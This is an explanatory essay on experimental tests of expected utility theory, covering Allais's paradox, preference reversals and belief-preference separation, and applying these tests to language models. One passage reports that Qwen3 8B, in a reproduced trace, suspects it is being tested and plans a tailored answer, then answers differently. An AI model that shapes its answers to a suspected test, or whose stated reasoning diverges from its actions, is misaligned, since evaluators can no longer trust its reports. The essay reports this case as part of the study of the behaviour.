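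Another approach is to measure how closely choices follow expected utility without claiming to test the theory. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fits a sensitivity parameter α that is 0 for a chooser who picks at random and grows without limit as the chance of choosing the option with the highest expected utility approaches 1. He notes that the result is conditional on the statistical model. A low α could come from a noisy expected-utility maximiser or from a chooser who reliably follows some other theory. Helzner tested whether temperature affects α in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets about urns with each model, and found a clear effect in two of the four combinations.

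### Allais's pairs

The French economist Maurice Allais published a test in 1953 that needs no utility scale at all. The chooser faces two decisions:

- A: $1 million for certain, or B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, or D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Under expected utility theory, choosing A over B means that

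u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

This reverses the earlier inequality. *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (2026) stresses that the contradiction doesn't depend on the utility function. Economists call these common-consequence pairs because the options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in one pair and nothing in the other. Under expected utility theory, the shared part cancels out when the options in a pair are compared.

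The related common-ratio test scales down the probabilities. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) analyses a version in which people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Both probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so an expected-utility maximiser should favour the same prize in both.

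Noise can make someone who otherwise maximises expected utility appear to violate the theory. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four. Suppose the gap between the original options is one standard deviation of the noise, in favour of the certain $3,000. The chooser then takes the $3,000 in 84% of cases. If the noise stays the same size when the probabilities are divided, the chooser takes the 25% chance of $3,000 in only 60% of cases. An experimenter who expects equal frequencies would mistake this difference for a violation.

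Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend comparing majorities instead. At 84% and 60%, the chooser favours the $3,000 side both times, so there is no violation. They prove that this test is unbiased under several models of noise, though some proofs need extra assumptions. The test detects the usual effect in 41% of 143 earlier experiments and the opposite in 7%. In more recent data from McGranaghan and colleagues, who used a wider range of lotteries, both figures are 10%. Departures from expected utility therefore seem real, but how often they appear depends on the lotteries.

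Common-consequence pairs are less vulnerable to this kind of noise. The gap in expected utility is the same between A and B as between C and D, namely 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0). If the noise is also the same size in both pairs, an expected-utility maximiser should choose A over B as often as C over D. Comparing the majority choice in each pair is still safer, since the noise may be larger in some lotteries than in others.

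Even a clear majority for A and D doesn't show which assumption is false. Most economists blame independence, but Helzner notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi accounted for the same choices by dropping completeness and keeping independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that the common-ratio choices can also satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the chooser gave up, so that winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain $3,000. As with Sen's apple, researchers have to decide in advance whether to let outcomes differ in this way.

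Expected utility can still be a useful approximation when choices violate it. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves that when choices satisfy a suitably relaxed version of the theory's conditions, some expected-utility function comes close to describing those choices.

### One set of choices, two utility functions

Many economists explain Allais's results with rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the lottery's other outcomes. Buchak defends a theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of rational choice. For a lottery with two outcomes, it gives

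value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the chooser's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chooser is more cautious and gives a 50% chance of improvement a weight of only 0.25.

For the earlier chooser, who is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of the best outcome, expected utility theory gives B a utility of 0.6. The risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p² gives it 0.6², or 0.36. The follow-up question from the standard gamble doesn't distinguish the theories, because both predict indifference between a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of the best outcome. Expected utility theory values each gamble at 0.3, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The risk-weighted theory values each at 0.09, since 0.5² × 0.36 and 0.3² both equal 0.09.

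The two theories agree because every lottery so far has offered one outcome or else the worst. Ranking such lotteries by p² × u gives the same order as ranking them by p × √u, which is an expected utility with different numbers. To separate the theories, an experimenter needs a lottery whose worse outcome is better than the worst of all. An example is a choice between

- a 50% chance of the best outcome, otherwise B, and
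- a 76% chance of the best outcome, otherwise the worst.

Expected utility theory values the lottery that includes B at 0.80 and the other lottery at 0.76, so the chooser should take the one that includes B. The risk-weighted theory values the lottery that includes B at 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.52 and the other at 0.76² ≈ 0.58, so the chooser should take the other.

Allais's common-consequence pairs also separate the theories. When a lottery has more than two outcomes, the risk-weighted theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has 0.5 and winning $5 million has 1. Then A is worth 0.5, B is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.495, C is worth 0.006 and D is worth 0.01. The chooser therefore prefers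 A to B and D to C, as many people do.

But the same chooser would pass every common-ratio test. Squaring the probabilities changes 80% and 100% to 64% and 100%, and changes 20% and 25% to 4% and 6.25%, so the ratio is 0.64 in both pairs. An experimenter who used only common-ratio pairs would therefore find no violation of expected utility.

A common-consequence pair can also miss a violation if its options aren't closely matched. If $1 million had a utility of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the risk-weighted chooser would take B and D, which expected utility theory allows. An experimenter can deal with this by varying the chance of $5 million in B and D, while keeping B's chance of $1 million at 89%. An expected-utility maximiser will switch from A to B and from C to D at the same percentage. The risk-weighted chooser with a utility of 0.5 for $1 million switches to B at 10.5% but to D at 7.8%, and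 any percentage between those produces the Allais pattern.

### Measuring utility in equal steps

The trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996, measures utility in a way that works under expected utility and rank-dependent theories alike. Every lottery in the following example is a coin toss. The experimenter looks for an amount x that makes the chooser indifferent between

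- x or $0, and
- $100 or $16.

The second lottery has a better consolation prize, so x must be more than $100 to make up for it. The experimenter then uses x as the starting point and looks for an amount y that makes the chooser indifferent between

- y or $0, and
- x or $16.

Let w be the weight the chooser gives to the larger prize. Under expected utility, w is 0.5. Under a rank-dependent theory, it can be any number between 0 and 1, but it is the same in all four lotteries, because the larger prize always has a 50% chance and is always the better outcome. The two indifferences are

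w u(x) + (1 − w) u($0) = w u($100) + (1 − w) u($16)

w u(y) + (1 − w) u($0) = w u(x) + (1 − w) u($16)

Rearranging them gives

u(x) − u($100) = ((1 − w) / w) × (u($16) − u($0))

u(y) − u(x) = ((1 − w) / w) × (u($16) − u($0))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from $100 to x adds as much utility as the step from x to y. The experimenter doesn't need to know w.

For example, if the chooser's utility is the square root of the amount and w is 0.5, then x is $196 and y is $324. The utilities of $100, x and y are 10, 14 and 18, so each step adds 4. If w is 0.4, x is $256 and y is $484, and each step adds 6. In both cases x is halfway between $100 and y in utility.

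The experimenter can now test expected utility by offering a choice between x for certain and a coin toss between $100 and y. An expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent. The chooser with a w of 0.4 takes x, because the coin toss is worth only four tenths of the way from the utility of $100 to the utility of y. The experimenter can then raise the chance of y until this chooser is indifferent, to find the probability whose weight is exactly 0.5.

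The method's own assumptions can be tested. If a different pair of consolation prizes also leads from $100 to x, the assumptions imply that it will lead from x to y. If it leads to a different amount, the rank-dependent theories are wrong about this chooser too. Errors can also accumulate, since any mistake in x affects the measurement of y.

With a language model, an experimenter could take the indifference point to be the amount at which the model chooses each lottery half the time, after averaging out position effects. If the noise is symmetric, this method uses only the point where the frequency crosses 50%, not how fast the frequency changes around it. The noise therefore doesn't determine the utility scale, whereas in a Thurstone fit it does. The main outcomes have to be adjustable in small steps, so a kayak couldn't replace x. But a kayak and a horse could replace the $0 and the $16,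 if the chooser prefers the horse to the kayak and $100 to either.

### Lotteries put to recent language models

Several recent models come close to maximising expected money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure option:

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took the gamble when its expected value was lower |
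|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure option, taking the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. Maximising expected money is a special case of maximising expected utility, with utility proportional to the amount, so the models in the top row conform closely to the theory on these gambles. A slight preference for the sure option is also compatible with the theory.

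Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar pattern among models trained to reason at length. They gave 20 models and 360 people three basic pairs of lotteries, varying the order, the wording and whether the models had to explain their choices. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always maximises the expected payoff. The leading conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues used lotteries on which people tend to depart from the theory.

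A cautious expected-utility maximiser would also turn down some gambles with higher expected payoffs, so the low correlations don't show that conversational models violate expected utility. The models' sensitivity to order and wording is stronger evidence against any fixed utility function. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B behaves like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaves like a reasoning model. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, all the models moved away from maximising expected payoff, the conversational models most of all.

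*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests independence directly, by checking whether mixing the same lottery into both options reverses a model's preference. Models that reason before answering satisfied independence most often. But the prompt for this test tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the test partly measures whether the model can follow that instruction. The paper's example is also very easy, offering a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the $30 lottery, including someone who follows a rank-dependent theory, so the example can't distinguish rank-dependent theories from expected utility.

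Tak and colleagues also fitted weighting and utility curves to Qwen3 4B's choices between gambles and sure sums, this time without telling it to maximise money. With reasoning turned on, both curves were close to straight lines, as they would be for someone who maximises expected money. However, choices between a sure sum and a gamble that pays either a prize or nothing can't determine both curves. Someone who maximises expected money is indifferent between $50 and a 50% chance of $100. So is someone whose utility is the square root of money and who weights a probability by its square root, since √0.5 × √100 = √50. These two people would make the same choices whatever the prize and its probability. A gamble that pays something either way could distinguish them.

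By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of risky choice to a different task and found that every language model it tested distorted probabilities more than people did. The language models were older, and some, including DeepSeek's, followed their fitted valuations very consistently, so consistent choices do not show that a model treats probabilities without distortion.

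A test can also have the wrong structure for its purpose. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a test of the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour sure outcomes. The experimenter takes two lotteries, replaces the one with the lower expected value with a certain payment of that value, and checks whether the chooser switches to it. But an expected-utility maximiser can switch too. If utility is the square root of money, an 80% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 8, which is more than a 50% chance of $140 (5.9) but less than a certain $70 (8.4). Switching in this test shows risk aversion, which doesn't violate expected utility. Allais's pairs avoid the problem by holding the prizes fixed.

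Allais's pairs are also famous, so a language model may have read many discussions of the original numbers. It could then give a human-like answer by drawing on descriptions of people's choices, or a consistent answer by drawing on explanations of the supposed mistake. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested one model, Jev, on a classic problem that describes the same consequences as gains or as losses. People are usually more willing to take risks when they read about losses. Jev nearly always chose the certain option, but its reported probability of taking the risk changed with the wording. In the original problem, the loss wording raised this probability, as it would for people. In an edited version, the loss wording lowered it by an average of 10.67 percentage points. The human-like shift may therefore have come from recognising the problem,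 although the edit could have changed something else that affected the model's answers.

Ge and colleagues used lotteries that resemble the classic ones without copying them, to reduce the risk of memorisation. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on entirely new scenarios, and also presented the decisions as bare mathematics to see how much the language mattered. But a model can still recognise that it is in a test when the numbers and stories are new. In a reasoning trace that Tak and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3 8B has to choose between $20 and $30. It reasons that the question is probably testing whether it knows that it can't really make such a choice, and concludes that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answers "B", the $30.

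Researchers could build common-consequence pairs from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which would make memorised answers less useful. One choice would be between a kayak for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of a horse, an 89% chance of a kayak and a 1% chance of $10. The other would be between an 11% chance of a kayak and a 10% chance of a horse, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The algebra is the same as for Allais's choices between millions, but the model can't find the answer by averaging dollars. Varying the chance of the horse would show whether the model switches at the same point in both choices, and changing the 89% would make the pattern harder to recognise.

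## How experimenters handled the problem in preference reversals

The standard gamble explicitly assumes expected utility theory. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists asked people to state prices and paid them using a method that also assumes part of the theory. Many took the results as evidence against a different part, transitivity. After critics pointed out the assumption, experimenters found ways to test transitivity without it.

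### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Consider two bets:

- P-bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- $-bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The P-bet offers a likely small prize and the $-bet a less likely but larger one, and each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the P-bet but ask for more money to give up the $-bet. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet but would sell it for $3.50 and the $-bet for $5. If those prices are accurate, the person prefers the $-bet to $4, $4 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet, which is a cycle.

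Psychologists reported this pattern, called preference reversal, in the early 1970s. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic described in *Reversals of Preferences in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 73% of the participants put a higher price on the $-bet every time they had chosen the P-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people attend mainly to the probabilities when they choose and to the amounts of money when they name a price.

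Economists suspected that the reversals came from carelessness, since little depended on people's answers. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested this by offering real money, and the reversals became more common. People who had chosen the P-bet priced the $-bet higher 56% of the time when nothing depended on their answers, and 70% of the time when money did. The opposite reversal was less common. When money depended on their answers, people who had chosen the $-bet priced the P-bet higher about 13% of the time.

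### What a selling price assumes

Experimenters used a mechanism that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 to give people a reason to state their true prices. The experimenter gives someone a bet and asks for the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the bet for the full offer. Otherwise, they keep the bet and play it.

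Suppose a bet is worth $5 to its owner. If she states a price of $3 instead of $5, she does worse only when the offer is at least $3 but less than $5, because she then sells the bet for less than it is worth to her. With either price, she keeps the bet at offers below $3 and sells it at offers of $5 or more. If she states a price above $5, she may keep the bet when she would rather have had the offer, so $5 seems to be her best answer.

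But she has to name the price before she knows the offer, so she is choosing between two large lotteries over offers and bets. Stating $5 gives her a better result for some offers and the same result for the rest. The conclusion that stating $5 is better overall relies on independence, the condition that improving one part of a lottery improves the whole.

A chooser who violates independence can do better by stating a price that differs from what a bet is worth to them. The cautious chooser from the previous section squares probabilities. If their utility is the amount of money, a 90% chance of $3 is worth 0.81 × 3 = $2.43 and a 30% chance of $18 is worth 0.09 × 18 = $1.62, so they choose the 90% chance of $3. If they then have to price each bet, with offers equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $18, and they treat the whole procedure as one lottery, their best prices are about $2.70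 for the 90% chance of $3 and $3.34 for the 30% chance of $18. They produce a preference reversal by choosing the first bet but pricing the second higher, even though their ranking is complete and transitive.

This happens because high offers already give the chooser a 50% chance of getting more than $9. When probabilities are squared, raising a chance from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525 to its weight, while raising it from 0% to 5% adds only 0.0025. A small chance of a large prize therefore gets more weight in the pricing task than it does alone.

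Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that experiments of this kind can elicit the true value of every bet if and only if the person's preferences are linear in the probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. People with transitive preferences could therefore show preference reversals if they violate the independence axiom.

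### Paying for one task at random

In most of these experiments, the experimenter set several tasks and paid for only one, picked at random at the end. Paying for every task would let earlier winnings affect later choices. In 1986 Charles Holt argued that paying for one random task also relies on the independence axiom.

Suppose there are four tasks, three of which pay nothing. The fourth is a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Since the experimenter pays for that task only a quarter of the time, the person is in effect choosing between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The common-ratio test uses these same two pairs of options. Someone who prefers the certain $3,000 but switches to the $4,000 gamble when the probabilities are scaled down would choose the gamble in the experiment, and the experimenter would record the opposite of what they would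 choose if it were the only task.

Holt's argument also assumes reduction, meaning that people treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Uzi Segal showed in 1988 that the pricing mechanism can also fail for people who violate reduction. But paying for one random task does not distort the answers of someone who treats each question as if it were the only one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, cite strong experimental evidence that most people do this.

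In a choice list, people choose between the same lottery and each of a series of sure payments, and usually one of these choices is selected at random and paid out. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of such a list than when it was presented alone. They note that Karni and Safra's argument can explain this.

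So a reversal had at least four possible explanations: the person's preferences might violate transitivity, independence or reduction, or the person might judge bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. This is the Duhem problem again, and the experimenters dealt with it by changing how they asked people about the bets.

### Separating cycles from bad prices

The payment method can't explain every reversal, because people also make them when no payment depends on their answers, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first two experiments. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) compared a group that answered hypothetically with a group that had a financial incentive, and found no systematic difference. Their incentive avoided the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Participants knew they might play whichever bet in a pair they had priced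 higher, so only the order of their prices mattered.

To find out whether the reversals came from cycles or from bad prices, Tversky and colleagues added a sure amount to each pair. One set consisted of a 97% chance of $4, a 31% chance of $16, and $3.85 for certain. Participants priced both bets and chose between all three options, two at a time. The researchers then looked at people who chose the P-bet over the $-bet but priced the $-bet above the sure amount and the P-bet below it. Their choices between each bet and the sure amount show what went wrong:

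| Choices involving the sure amount | Diagnosis | Share of these reversals |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet over sure amount, sure amount over P-bet | The choices form a cycle | 10% |
| Sure amount over both bets | Price of the $-bet too high | 65.5% |
| Both bets over sure amount | Price of the P-bet too low | 6.1% |
| P-bet over sure amount, sure amount over $-bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In nine cases out of ten, the person's choices were transitive and at least one of their prices was inconsistent with those choices. Most often, people said they would want more than $3.85 for the $-bet but took the $3.85 when they had to choose between them. Tversky and colleagues' explanation is that people give more weight to the amounts of money in the bets when they have to answer in money. They found a similar reversal with payments at different dates, which involve no probabilities, so independence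 does not apply.

Loomes and colleagues removed prices altogether. They asked 200 people to choose between two options at a time, with some pairs drawn from sets of three, such as a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. If reversals came only from mistakes in pricing, these choices should show no systematic cycles.

The experimenters expected cycles in one direction because of regret theory. In this theory, the value of a prize also depends on what the rejected option would have paid, and large differences between the two count disproportionately. Someone might choose the £8 bet over the £18 bet and the sure £4 over the £8 bet, but choose the £18 bet over the sure £4 because missing out on £18 by taking £4 would be too painful.

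Of the 200 people, 98 made cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 made none. Paying for one random question can't explain the difference between the two directions, even on Holt's assumptions. Each person answered 20 questions, so either cycle gave them the same overall lottery, with a one in twenty chance of playing each of the three options. Someone who saw the experiment as a single lottery would have had no reason to favour either direction.

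Random errors can make one cycle more common than the other, although Loomes and colleagues also thought they would make both equally common. Someone who ranks the sure £4 first and the £18 bet last needs one error to produce the predicted cycle and two to produce the opposite one. With a 10% error rate, the predicted cycle would appear 8.1% of the time and the opposite one 0.9%. But errors at the same rate on all three questions can't produce either cycle more than 14.8% of the time, and for one set of options, 28 out of 100 people produced the predicted cycle and only one produced the opposite.

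The possibility that people's rankings changed between choices is harder to rule out. In that set, 51% chose the P-bet over the $-bet, 88% the sure amount over the P-bet, and 70% the $-bet over the sure amount. For any mixture of transitive rankings, these percentages can total at most 200% (the triangle inequality). They total 209%, but with only 100 people the excess could be chance. The cycles are therefore good evidence that pricing mistakes don't explain everything, but weaker evidence that anyone has a fixed intransitive preference.

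Karni and Safra (1984), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk*, claimed that no experiment could overcome the difficulty they identified. That may be true of attempts to get accurate prices from people who violate independence, but testing transitivity doesn't require accurate prices. The reversals persisted when experimenters removed the pricing mechanism, but most of the apparent intransitivity disappeared when they replaced prices with choices. Experimenters can test other disputed violations the same way, by changing the question so that the result no longer depends on the suspect assumption and seeing whether the violation remains.

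### Two ways of asking a language model for a price

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking six language models about value. Each prompt included a short statement from an imaginary customer, such as someone who would accept a less convenient flight for a low fare. The model had to judge what this customer would pay, not report its own preferences. Some AI assistants similarly estimate a user's utility function from a model's answers and then act on it.

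In one type of question, the customer stated the most they would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the other, the customer considered two items with their prices and stated how much the price of the second would have to change for them to be indifferent between the two items. A positive answer means the customer prefers the second offer at its current price.

Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and up to $300 for flight B. If A costs $360 and B costs $220, A is $40 below the customer's maximum and B is $80 below, so B's price could rise by $40 before the customer is indifferent between them. If the model answers $100 when asked directly how much B's price could rise, that is $60 more than its estimates imply.

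Ford and colleagues used flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three customers for each. They asked every model 300 questions, 15 times each and always in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. For each customer, they then looked for the dollar values of the items that came closest to reproducing all the averages. They didn't require the values to follow any pattern, such as a fixed amount for each hour of travel.

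For five of the models, the test rejected a single set of values for each of the nine customers. For Qwen, it rejected one for four of them. The table shows the typical error left after the best fit, as a percentage of the average listed price. It also shows how many of 48 comparisons had a statistically significant gap between the two types of question, and how many had significant preferences for opposite offers.

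| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Significant gaps | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce about two significant gaps in 48. Qwen has the fewest, but this probably doesn't mean it is the most consistent, since it also has the largest error on hotels. Its answers may have varied more, which would make a gap harder to detect with 15 repetitions. The hotel fits were also less flexible than the others, with three values to account for 23 averages, compared with 19 values for 38 averages in the flight fits.

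The models were more consistent when all the questions were of one type. Ford and colleagues compared a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a route through a third offer. The gap was significant in between 6% and 69% of cases, depending on the model, but it was usually smaller than the gap between question types, and the direct and summed answers rarely favoured opposite offers. For every model, average errors were larger when the route split a change, such as extra floor space, into 8 or 16 steps instead of two, although this check covered only four routes.

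The pricing mechanism's problem doesn't arise for these gaps, since nobody paid the models and the offers contained no lotteries. But Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to a customer however much the customer has already spent. This assumption fails for a customer with a tight budget. Someone with $300 to spend might pay all of it for either a good hotel or a superb one, so the two maximum prices would be equal. If both hotels cost $100, the same customer might still pay $80 more for the superb one. A model that described this customer perfectly would fail the test. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes binding budgets, and one of their apartment hunters mentions a budget.

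The statements are also vague. A customer who would pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight hasn't said how much more, and a model may interpret this differently depending on the question. Averaging 15 answers doesn't remove that difference. People might do no better at the same task, but Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

Researchers could avoid the assumption about the value of a dollar by choosing different offers. Suppose the model's maximum price for flight A is above A's listed price, and its maximum for flight B is below B's. The customer should then prefer buying A to buying nothing, and buying nothing to buying B. If the model chooses B over A when it compares them directly, its answers form a cycle whatever a dollar is worth to the customer. Researchers could then find out whether the cycle comes from the maximum prices or from the choices by asking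 the model to choose between each flight and buying nothing, just as Tversky and colleagues used the sure amount.

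## Separating beliefs from preferences

Allais told his subjects the probability of every prize. In most decisions, though, people have to judge the probabilities themselves, so an observer who sees only their choices has to infer their beliefs as well as their preferences.

Suppose an AI system decides which patients to treat for an illness. It can raise a false alarm by treating a healthy patient, or miss a case by failing to treat an ill one. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and not treating has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed case). A system that minimises expected cost therefore treats the patient when

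p / (1 − p) × (cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm) ≥ 1

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of illness. A system that assigns illness a 20% probability and weights a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm gets 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it only just treats. So does a system that assigns illness a 50% probability and weights both errors equally, because 1 × 1 = 1.

Observing decisions about more patients doesn't separate the systems' beliefs from their preferences. If one system's odds are always a quarter of the other's, and its cost ratio is four times as high, the two will treat the same patients. Choice frequencies could distinguish them only if we assume something about how noise varies with the stakes.

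Helzner describes the same problem in his statistical model. At realistic sample sizes, choices can show how reliably a system picks the option with the highest expected utility, but they provide little information about the system's beliefs and utilities.

### How Ramsey and Savage separated them

Ramsey began with a statement that the person has no stake in, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose someone who prefers a horse to $10 is indifferent between

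- a horse if the coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and
- $10 if the coin lands heads and a horse if it lands tails.

If they thought heads more likely than tails, they would want the horse on heads. So they must consider both outcomes equally likely, and the observer can use the coin to measure utilities. As in the standard gamble, if the person is indifferent between a kayak for certain and a coin toss between a horse (utility 1) and $10 (utility 0), the kayak has a utility of 0.5.

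The observer can then use these utilities to measure other beliefs. Suppose the person is also indifferent between the kayak and a bet that gives them a horse if a certain patient is ill and $10 if not. The bet must also have a utility of 0.5, so the person thinks the patient is 50% likely to be ill.

In 1954, Savage measured beliefs before utilities. In a simplified version of his method, the observer offers a choice between $10 if the patient is ill and $10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, then varies the number of red balls. Someone who is indifferent when 20 balls are red thinks illness is 20% likely. The observer doesn't need to know the utility of $10, because the prize is the same in both bets. This method would distinguish the two treatment systems, since one would be indifferent at 20 red balls and the other at 50.

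But the method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world, which economists call state-independence. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks she has only a 50% chance of surviving, because money would mean little to him if she died.

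The assumption can greatly change the inferred probability. Suppose someone thinks illness is 20% likely, but $10 is worth four times as much to them if the patient is ill. The bet on illness is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With 50 red balls, the bet on the urn is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.8. They are therefore indifferent between the two bets at 50 red balls, and the observer wrongly concludes that they think illness is 50% likely.

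Choices can reveal some violations of state-independence. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains, and sunglasses to an umbrella when it doesn't, values prizes differently in different states. But if illness makes every prize four times as valuable, the person's ranking of the prizes is the same in illness and in health, and their choices can meet all of Savage's conditions. Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from these choices only because it represents them with utilities that don't vary between states. Edi Karni and other economists have objected that these probabilities may not be the person's actual beliefs.

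Ramsey's approach offers a way round this, because he let the prize include the state. An experimenter could offer a choice between two coin tosses:

- the patient is ill and you get $10, or the patient is healthy and you get nothing, and
- the patient is ill and you get nothing, or the patient is healthy and you get $10.

Someone who values $10 equally whether the patient is ill or healthy is indifferent between the two tosses, while someone who values it more when the patient is ill prefers the toss that pays in that case. The test is awkward to run with real prizes because nobody can decide a patient's health by tossing a coin. Most questions to language models are hypothetical, so researchers could easily ask this one, provided the model answers on the assumption that the coin alone decides whether the patient is ill.

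### Lotteries without stated probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues describe the expected utility property as a link between how a chooser evaluates outcomes and how it thinks the world works. They used both lotteries with stated probabilities and implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, the outcome "a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028" doesn't specify the candidate. Under expected utility theory, the utility of a Democratic win should be the average of the utilities of each candidate winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each candidate is to win.

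An implicit lottery is a weak test unless researchers know the model's beliefs. Suppose a Democratic victory has a fitted utility of 0.4, and victories by the only two possible Democratic candidates have fitted utilities of 0 and 1. This fits expected utility theory if the model thinks the second candidate would be the winner in 40% of Democratic victories. Any other value between 0 and 1 would also fit the theory for some probability, so only a value outside that range would contradict it. Asking the model for its probabilities makes the test stricter, but a mismatch could mean that the model violates expected utility theory, that its stated probabilities aren't the ones it uses to choose, or that the utility scale inferred from noise is wrong.

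### Testing stated probabilities without a utility function

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to decide whether to diagnose the condition in the same patient, rule it out or defer. They made no assumption about what the models value, whereas experimenters who pay people for accurate probabilities, as is often done, assume that people want money.

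The sufficiency condition requires that, once the model's stated probability is known, its decision adds no information about whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 20 of the diagnosed patients have the disease but only 10 of the cleared patients do, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability does not.

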